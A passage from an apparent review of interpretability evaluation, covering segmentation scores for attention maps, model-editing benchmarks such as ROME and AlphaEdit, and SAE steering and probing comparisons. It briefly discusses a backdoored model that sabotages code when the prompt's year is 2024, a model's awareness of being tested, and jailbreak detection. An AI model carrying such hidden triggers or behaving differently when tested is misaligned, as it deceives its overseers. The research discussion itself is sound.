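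Helbling and colleagues also used the score to design their method, comparing layers, noise levels and forms of attention by how well the resulting maps segmented images. The masks were best at the middle of the noise schedule, not with the least noisy version of a photograph as one might expect, so they used that noise level in Flux. This is a sensible way to build a segmenter, but the score can't show whether the same settings give the most accurate account of what Flux does when it generates an image.

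None of the experiments addresses a safety question. The introduction mentions safety as a reason to interpret such models, and the impact statement suggests that the method "could be used to understand the biases present in models". Testing that suggestion would require a measure other than segmentation scores, because a map of "doctor" could still outline every doctor perfectly if Flux drew nearly all doctors as men.

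### The map as a product to be improved

In *MAVISEG* (August 2026), Chakraborty, Che and colleagues treat ConceptAttention as a segmenter whose masks could be better. They call a text-to-image model with unchanged weights "a competitive open-vocabulary segmenter", meaning one that accepts any concept a user can name. They then ask why its masks still have hollow interiors and spill over edges.

MAVISEG makes three corrections to the map. It averages the scores over several noise levels. It collects visual examples of each concept from 300 unlabelled images, so that it can compare a patch with examples of dogs as well as the word "dog". Finally, it shares scores between patches with similar features, so that patches with confident scores help fill in uncertain ones.

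| Benchmark | ConceptAttention mIoU | With MAVISEG |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 52.7 | 57.4 |
| Pascal Context | 44.6 | 50.6 |
| ADE20K | 22.2 | 24.6 |
| Cityscapes | 19.0 | 23.1 |
| COCO-Object | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| COCO-Stuff | 30.8 | 35.7 |

The mean gain is 4.0 points. On VOC, the step that lets similar patches influence one another accounts for most of the improvement, since it adds 3.7 points when used alone.

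A map that leaves the middle of a dog empty is a segmentation error, but it might accurately show where Flux stores its information about dogs. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that Flux's features contain the missing evidence, but ConceptAttention loses it by reading each patch separately. This is plausible, because their corrections use Flux's own features and no annotated masks. But they judge the filled-in maps against outlines drawn by people and don't test whether the added patches affect anything Flux does.

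This line of work fits the claim that scores shape what researchers do, but it is weak evidence that such research makes AI more capable. Flux still generates the same images as before. Chakraborty and colleagues compare MAVISEG only with other methods that need no training, and they acknowledge that training a segmenter improves accuracy. Helbling and colleagues likewise left Segment Anything, a well-known segmentation model, out of their comparison because it was trained on a large dataset.

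A segmentation score can also expose a fault in an explanation. ConceptAttention's map for one concept depends on which other concepts the user lists, which is a problem if the map is supposed to show where Flux represents that concept. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, measured this by adding concepts to the list. ConceptAttention's mIoU on VOC images with a single concept was then 0.645. Averaging the map over all subsets of the other concepts raised the score to 0.768. The original test used a fixed background list, so it gave little sign of this weakness. Baniecki and colleagues call segmentation a proxy, and it was useful here because they changed the list of concepts.

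Other researchers train the model itself to produce better maps. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, November 2026) added two training objectives to DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels, to push different attention heads to attend to different regions. Under Chefer and colleagues' procedure, the attention maps improved from 63.67 to 67.29 mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation. Classification accuracy fell slightly, from 81.7% to 80.3% on one test and from 82.6% to 81.8% on another, so in this case the segmentation score was not a proxy for general capability.

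Nozawa and colleagues present the clearer maps as an improvement in interpretability. The heads do seem to have more distinct roles, which might make the model easier to analyse. But the researchers didn't test whether the maps were a better guide to the model's outputs, and they leave analysis of its failures to future work.

### Location and cause

Defenders of segmentation can reasonably reply to the snow example that ConceptAttention claims to show where Flux represents a concept the user has named, not why a classifier chose the label "wolf". A human outline is a fair standard for that purpose. A high score is also hard to get by accident, because ConceptAttention trains nothing on masks and the information about location has to come from Flux.

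This reply works for high scores, but a low score is harder to interpret. The method may be poor, the model may not encode where the object is, or the model may represent the object in a way that doesn't match its outline. The standing objection to probes also applies, because even a perfect map of a representation doesn't show whether the model uses it, and an auditor usually needs to know that.

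In medical imaging, how well an explanation locates an object can differ widely from how faithfully it reflects what the model used. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (October 2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues trained networks to identify three types of brain tumour from 3,064 MRI slices. One version had an extra training objective that rewarded saliency maps for staying consistent when an image was flipped or cropped. They measured whether the maps highlighted the tumour, and separately whether the highlighted pixels affected the prediction.

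| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest point of the map lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total weight inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion: confidence as top pixels return (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion: confidence as top pixels disappear (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

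The maps agreed better with the radiologists' outlines, but one measure of faithfulness improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. This shows that a clear gain in agreement can occur without a consistent gain in faithfulness. The study used one dataset, one type of network and one random seed, so it doesn't show that the two generally diverge.

The results for pituitary tumours resemble the snow example. Both networks identified these tumours with over 94% accuracy, but the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Earlier work had found that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy. The maps might therefore be poor, or they might correctly show that the networks use other parts of the image. Akter and colleagues say their results can't show which is true, and a localisation score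 would count both cases as failures.

Newer tests are meant to work without human outlines. *AnswerMap* (2026) proposes two for models that answer questions about images. In the first, researchers ask the model to point to the object and check whether the map has a high value at that spot. In the second, they delete the highlighted region, ask the question again, and compare how often the answer changes with how often it changes when they delete a random region of the same size. In the snow example, the faithful map would score higher on the deletion test, because removing the snow would change the answer. It might not score higher on the pointing test, since a model could point correctly at a wolf that it had recognised from the snow.

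Deletion tests also have problems. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which examines them on breast MRI, notes that results depend on the size of the deleted pieces, what replaces them, and whether researchers track the model's confidence in its own prediction or in the correct answer. Deletion can also produce images unlike any in the model's training data, so confidence may drop because the image is unfamiliar. These tests are still better suited to auditing than outlines are, because they check explanations against the model's behaviour.

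### Cues that nobody has named

A faithful map may still not help the person looking at it. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used a saliency method to show that a classifier identified wolves by a spurious cue, snow. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also expose such cues when nobody knows what to look for.

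The researchers planted the cues themselves. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age from the altered set. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a network depended on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They labeled the network spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the cue, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

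When the tag was present and the researchers knew about it, the saliency maps highlighted it. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score near 0, maps of the bone-age network scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag for a normal network that did not use it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. None of the methods reliably revealed dependence on the blur.

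To test whether the methods could reveal an unknown cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of spurious and normal networks on X-rays without the tag. They concluded that the methods would not alert anyone to the cue. Their results are more mixed, since the two networks' maps had similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. But an auditor usually has no clean copy of the model for comparison, and a map of an X-ray without a tag can't highlight a tag.

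They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for the classifier that relied on a spurious cue was 4. Among participants who saw explanations but were not warned about possible cues, the median was 3 for each of the three types of explanation. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who were warned, only those using TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user specifies, rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

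*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation and concludes that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues. The disagreement is about how much information the explanations contain, and scoring that information doesn't show that people will notice it.

TCAV's success depended on someone suspecting the right concept. ConceptAttention has the same limitation, because it draws maps only for the words a user supplies. An auditor who did not suspect a hospital tag would have no reason to type "tag".

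## Model editing scores as a test of understanding

Segmentation scores compare an explanation with an outline that a person has drawn, while model editing tests an explanation by using it to change the model. If researchers know where a language model stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they should be able to change the weights there so that the model's answers place it in Paris. This test seems hard to pass by accident, and many researchers have treated a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right part of the model.

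### Locating a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed the best-known version of this test. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and searched for it with a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers record all its activations.
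2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one recorded activation, at one word and one layer.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If noise cut the probability from 0.92 to 0.001 and the restored activation raised it to 0.301, the effect would be 0.3.

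Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward modules, the parts of a layer that process each word separately. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that these modules in the middle layers act as a lookup table, taking in a subject and returning facts about it.

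Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one entry in the supposed table. It computes a key $k_*$, the vector that represents the subject at the chosen layer, and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then replaces the weight matrix $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and limits the damage to them.

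As a two-dimensional example of the formula, let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, let the Space Needle have the key (1, 0), and let the value (1, 0) mean Seattle and (0, 1) mean Paris. The edit adds (−1, 1) times the first coordinate of the input key to the output, so the Space Needle now gives (0, 1), which is Paris. A subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, but a subject with the more similar key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change, so an edit can also change facts about similar subjects.

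### Three scores for one edit

To measure such leaks, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to insert into models. Three scores have since become standard:

- **Efficacy** is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, on the prompt used for the edit.
- **Generalisation** is the share of reworded prompts on which the new answer also beats the old one.
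- **Specificity** is the share of prompts about similar subjects, for which the old answer is true, on which the old answer still wins.

One edit by Meng and colleagues changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. It counts towards efficacy if the model gives "medicine" a higher probability than "physics" after "Pierre Curie's area of work is", even if the probabilities are only 3% and 2%. For generalisation, "medicine" must also be more probable when the prompt describes Curie's work in other words. For specificity, "physics" must still be more probable for Curie's "neighbours", which are other physicists such as Robert Millikan. A typical record has two rewordings and ten prompts about neighbours. An edit that passes on the original prompt, both rewordings and eight of the ten neighbour prompts scores 100, 100 and 80. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 92.3.

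In the experiment, the model edited with ROME wrote that Curie collaborated with "a fellow physician" and invented the first vaccine. It still mistakenly called Millikan an astronomer, as it had before the edit. After the same edit with MEND, a rival method, the model wrote that Millikan worked in medicine too.

| GPT-2 XL on CounterFact | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
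| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

These scores improve on an older benchmark, zsRE, where every method compared scored between 23 and 25 on specificity because the test facts were unrelated to the edited ones.

Meng and colleagues also used the edits as evidence about how the model stores facts. They tried ROME at different words and layers, and it worked best at the last word of the subject in the middle layers, where tracing had found the largest average effects. They concluded that they had an "accurate understanding" of both where and how the model stores facts. They presented ROME as a tool for studying storage, not as a practical way to update models.

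### Successful edits in the wrong place

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this conclusion one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, and measured the tracing effect for each fact at nine layers. They then edited the fact at each of those layers and recorded what fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, edits at a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there.

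They found no such relation. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits to layers 4–9 changed them.

This is compatible with what Meng and colleagues saw, because they compared averages. Tracing effects and edit success can both peak in the middle layers on average even if the location of a particular fact does not help predict where to edit it.

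ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. This weakens editing as a test of where a model stores a fact, because if an edit succeeds almost anywhere, its success at the predicted place is weak evidence for the prediction. In the toy network that classifies film reviews, an engineer could make every verdict positive by lowering the threshold from zero to −1,000. The change would work perfectly, but it wouldn't show that the threshold had stored anything about films.

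Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. Information builds up across layers, so an edit in one layer may override what others contribute. They also tried variants of the task, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, which is closer to what someone removing dangerous knowledge would want. Across all variants and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

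"Does Localization Inform Editing?" still finds some value in tracing, which drew attention to the last word of the subject, where ROME works better than at other words. But the paper argues that tracing measures where a model carries information, while editing measures where an intervention changes the output. How well an edit works therefore doesn't show whether the explanation that led to it is right.

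Later results vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words, and found that the correlation between tracing and edit success across layers was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. Like Meng's, this comparison is between layers, so it doesn't contradict the fact-by-fact result. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed one fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt.

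Some researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit a model, as in *Moir* (2026), but others skip it. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applied ROME to moral judgements at a software library's default layer.

### AlphaEdit

Damage from edits accumulates when researchers make thousands of them in the same model. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, addressed this by restricting the directions in which an edit can change the weights. They collect keys for knowledge they want to preserve, estimated from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, in a matrix $K_0$. They then compute a projection $P$ for which $\Delta P K_0 = 0$ whatever the edit $\Delta$ is, so that

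$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

The edited matrix gives the same output as before for every key in $K_0$.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose AlphaEdit has to protect the similar subject with the key (0.6, 0.8). It can multiply the change by the first coordinate minus three quarters of the second. This factor is 1 for the Space Needle and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the protected subject. But the subject with the key (0, 1), which ROME's edit didn't affect, now gets a factor of −0.75. Protecting that subject too would leave no direction in which to make the edit. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so they have much more room for edits, but the guarantee still covers only the keys in the sample. It is also approximate, because Fang and colleagues treat directions in which the sampled keys vary very little as if they didn't vary at all.

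| Llama 3 (8B) after 2,000 CounterFact edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
| ROME | 64.40 | 61.42 | 49.44 |
| MEMIT, ROME's successor for many facts | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |

Fang and colleagues report that the projection improves most methods of this kind by an average of 36.7%. Specificity still fell by more than 21 points, so the edits affected neighbouring facts.

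In April 2025, ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, named *AlphaEdit* one of its three Outstanding Papers (ICLR, 2025). AlphaEdit takes the step of locating facts from earlier work and changes only the update, so the large rise in scores came with no new account of where models store facts. This is a clear case of a leading conference rewarding a better editor, but it doesn't show that scores were the reason, because the committee also considered theoretical insight and AlphaEdit includes a proof. The conference also rewarded safety research, since another of the three papers explained why safety training often affects only the first few words of a model's answer.

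### Tests closer to ordinary use

An edited model might rank "medicine" above "physics" in a direct comparison and still write something else. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods by using them to correct models' wrong answers. Edits succeeded about 96% of the time in the usual tests, but the average was 38.5% when Llama 2 had to answer the questions normally. Harder questions explain little of the gap, because scores also fell sharply on the existing benchmarks.

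Two features of the usual tests accounted for most of the inflation. The first is teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier words of the answer at each step. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets the first word wrong, it still receives "Wilhelm Conrad" before it has to produce "Röntgen". The second is that the tests cut off the output once it is as long as the correct answer. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The shortened output, "April 1st", counts as correct. In one comparison on Llama 3, letting the model finish its answer lowered ROME's success rate from 95% to 48%.

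Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits one after another. A version of fine-tuning still succeeded 40.5% of the time, but the other methods averaged 9.3%. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) points out that an edited model can also give the new answer and then return to the old one. The paper counts an edit as successful only if the output contains the new answer and not the old one.

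Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that edits only link a name to a word. They edited a model to change the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, then asked it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should not answer "English". On a CounterFact dataset, Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6% of ordinary prompts and still gave it to 73.1% of negated ones.

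Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods they tested collapse on all four of their datasets, but their results vary more than that suggests. On one dataset, AlphaEdit produced the new answer for only 4.2% of negated prompts, compared with 65.4% of ordinary ones. Unedited language models may also handle negation badly, which could explain part of the failure.

In their other test, which is harder to dismiss, they showed edited models a statement of the new fact and asked whether it was true. Qwen 2.5, edited with AlphaEdit, produced the new answer 86.0% of the time on the CounterFact dataset but judged the statement correctly only 31.2% of the time. If the edit had changed what the model treats as true, the second score should have been higher.

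*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original experiments with the published code. It reproduced the three main scores almost exactly (99.25, 93.40 and 68.96 on Llama 3), but the edited models wrote incoherent text. Replacing a faulty text-generation function seemed to fix the output of the unedited models but not of the edited ones. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the remaining problem came from the code or from the edits.

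They also tested the method with more edits than its developers had. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was 48–49% on all four models they tested, about what random guessing would give. By 10,000 edits, two of the models had partly or almost fully recovered, and nobody has explained why. After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen 2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, perhaps because their layers have a different structure.

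### What a successful intervention supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains in general terms why success at changing a model proves less than it seems to. The paper sorts claims into three levels. An associational claim is that an activation predicts a behaviour. An interventional claim is that changing the activation changes the behaviour on average over some set of prompts. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened on a particular prompt if the activation had been different.

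The main example is refusal. If researchers alter activations in a layer and a model starts refusing requests, they can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks. The intervention was enough to change the output, but other pathways might have done the same.

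By this standard, the ROME experiments support the claim that writing a certain vector into a middle layer changes the model's answers to the tested prompts. The claim that the model had stored the original fact in that layer needs more evidence. Researchers could check whether disabling the layer removes the fact and whether other layers can supply it instead, which Hase's results suggest is often possible.

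Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. Readers could read roughly half as claiming more than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". This was a pilot study, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

They argue that editing failures are predictable. Researchers seldom specify beforehand which prompts an edit should affect, so they can't tell from a high score how far the effect will reach. For instance, Meng and colleagues noted that editing a model's record of where the Space Needle is doesn't change what the model names as Seattle's iconic landmark. That takes a second edit, and researchers couldn't tell from any of the three scores that it was missing.

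### Removing a known fault

Editing could still be valuable for safety. Retraining a large model is expensive and may introduce new problems, so a developer who has found a harmful behaviour would like to remove it and leave everything else alone. Orgad and colleagues cite ROME and AlphaEdit as examples of interpretability work that leads to specific, tested actions. They consider targeted repairs one of the field's most useful prospects, though "not yet fully practical". A repair can also work without a correct theory of where the model stores knowledge. An edit that reliably stopped a model from helping to make a weapon would be useful even if the knowledge had originally been stored in a different layer from the one edited.

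But the repair would have to work when people rephrase their requests and when the model writes long answers, and edits are weakest under those conditions. The repair could also damage other safeguards. Suresh and Hariharan tested edited models on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama 3's score dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. This result is weak evidence about the risk from a single edit, but efficacy, generalisation and specificity don't measure refusals.

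The same experiments give little reason to worry that editing research makes models more capable. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Editing can correct an outdated fact, but so far its side effects have been a bigger concern than any general gain in ability. Someone could also misuse these methods to insert misinformation.

The scores seem to influence what people study. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) observes that most editing work concerns simple facts because they have a clear unit to change, a target answer and established metrics. The faults that worry safety researchers, such as a tendency to deceive, rarely have these features.

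Even a perfect editing method needs a user to specify what to change. ROME, for example, requires a subject, a relation and a new answer. A developer who knew about the trigger in the model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but sabotaged it when the year was 2024, could try to edit the trigger out. The developer would naturally test whether the model now writes secure code for 2024, including when the prompt expresses the date differently, and whether its code for 2023 is unchanged. The edit could pass all these tests even if the model also had a trigger for 2025 that the developer didn't know about.

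## Steering and classification scores, and the comparison with simple methods

Researchers mostly compare model editors with other model editors, but they can compare steering and classification methods with simple ones from outside interpretability, such as asking a language model to mention a topic or training an ordinary classifier. In early 2025 several groups made those comparisons, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), in which much of the field had invested heavily, did worse than the simple methods in most of them.

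### Adding a direction to an activation

To steer a model, researchers replace an activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha w,$$

where $w$ is a direction associated with some concept and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the network that classifies film reviews, steering with $w = (1, 1)$ and $\alpha = -5$ turns the activation (4, 2) into (−1, −3), which corresponds to minus two words of praise. No review could produce that activation. Language models pushed too far in this way tend to repeat themselves or write nonsense.

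Methods differ mainly in how they get $w$. The simplest, difference in means, takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. With an SAE, researchers look for a feature whose label matches the concept and use the direction the SAE learned for it.

A steered answer can mention the concept and still be useless, so the grade has to cover both. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had a language model give each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the user's instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

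$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A fluent, helpful answer that ignores the concept scores 0, and so does a page of "bridge bridge bridge".

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), intervening at two layers in each. For every concept they made 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. The models then answered ten ordinary instructions per concept while steered, such as recommending a place to visit while steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers used five instructions to choose the steering strength and the other five to measure the result. A separate test measured how well each method detected the concept in a text.

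| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

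Prompting beat the SAE on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, was the only activation-based method that came close to fine-tuning.

Using training examples to choose the SAE feature raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. The linear probe was among the best detectors and almost the worst at steering. As with causal tracing and model editing, finding where a model carries information poorly predicted where an intervention would work. The detection test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored within 0.03 of the best method.

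The 500 concepts were labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, so each supposedly had a matching SAE feature, which should have favoured the SAEs. But an automatic process wrote the labels, which often described individual words and missed broader ideas. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor scores partly reflect poor labels.

AxBench is closer to a test of control than to a capability benchmark. Stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions, so steering Gemma this way would not be useful for making it more capable. AxBench isn't an auditing test either, because the experimenter names the concept at the start. Even if prompting works well for getting a model to talk about a topic such as bridges, it would probably be a poor substitute for some safety uses of steering, such as suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it is being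 tested.

### How much of the gap came from choosing the wrong features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to the model's input, while others mainly affect its output. One feature in Gemma was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it slightly had no effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model write "school school school". Amplifying another feature produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, though that feature had no detectable connection to hair in the input.

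They look for the second kind by giving the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), amplifying a feature, and checking whether the words associated with it become more likely. Few features scored highly both on this test and on a matching test of the input. On AxBench with the 9-billion-parameter model, discarding features that had little effect on the output gave these steering scores:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
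|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement came before any filtering, so it must have been due to other differences in the set-up. The filtered averages also leave out the features that failed the filter, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. The SAEs were clearly better than their first scores suggested, but the table makes them look closer to LoRA and prompting than they were.

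*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced the labels instead. It matched SAE features with tags, such as "baseball", that users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had put on their posts, and it set a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though it still trailed prompting. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA was scored on the old concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels too, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might also have improved.

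Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the AI judge gave some answers a 0 for topic even though they matched the intended one. They think the comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair to feature steering, since developers train models to follow prompts. Even so, they describe steering as "controlled damage" and expect it to be less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

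*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer a model towards it.

### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made the broadest comparison on classification. Nobody knows which features a language model uses, so researchers had been judging SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted a task that was hard to fake. They expected SAEs to help with probing when data was scarce or messy, because a classifier choosing among a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn noise.

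The comparison used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether a name belonged to a basketball player. The SAE probes were classifiers trained on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines used the activations directly and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

The experiment simulated how someone would choose a tool in practice. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with SAE probes added. In an earlier analysis, they had picked the best method by its test score, and SAEs had seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets. That advantage disappeared when they chose by validation score.

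With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAEs gave no meaningful overall advantage when there were as few as two training examples, when classes were unbalanced or when up to half the training labels were flipped. They also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUROC 0.99), but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences.

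Researchers at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used the whole prompt and not just its end. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of the datasets, the share of tasks on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the standard probes a good way to use the whole prompt.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in a post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, reported a similar result on a safety-relevant task. The task was to detect whether a user meant to do harm, including when the user disguised the request with a jailbreak. The team chose it because they could describe it without mentioning interpretability, other people cared about it, and they thought SAEs might have an advantage on it.

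Researchers trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, using about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful requests used jailbreaks, and some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999.

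No single SAE feature could match this, even on the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs lacked some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction lost 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 on the new kinds.

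Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the right concepts or whether Gemma has no simple concept of harmful intent. They became less sure that even a perfect SAE should have won. Their decision also rested on AxBench, the results on the 113 datasets and a failed attempt to use SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, good uses for them shouldn't be so hard to find. These sources overlap somewhat, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both probing studies.

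The team paused basic research on SAEs and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They turned to comparing versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason before answering. They also concluded that linear probes were good enough for monitoring unsafe behaviour with little compute. The SAEs' weaker task score therefore moved the team's research closer to auditing.

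### The case that the comparisons helped

Many researchers took these results as evidence that the field had needed outside competition. Orgad and colleagues, for example, count AxBench as progress. The history of SAE scores supports this view, since better reconstruction made little difference to probing, a task people wanted done. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by Kantamneni and Engels, notes that reconstruction at a given level of sparsity had improved over that time, but probing with the newer designs showed no statistically significant gain.

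SAEBench, the field's standard test suite for SAEs, had similar problems. Its tests include classification, automatic labelling of features and the removal of misleading cues. Chanin (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026) audited six of them and found two unfit for use. One of the two is among the tests in the suite closest to a safety concern. It starts with a probe deliberately trained on biased data, in which, say, every doctor is a man, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off SAE features linked to gender. At some settings, an SAE's score on this test fell as its training went on.

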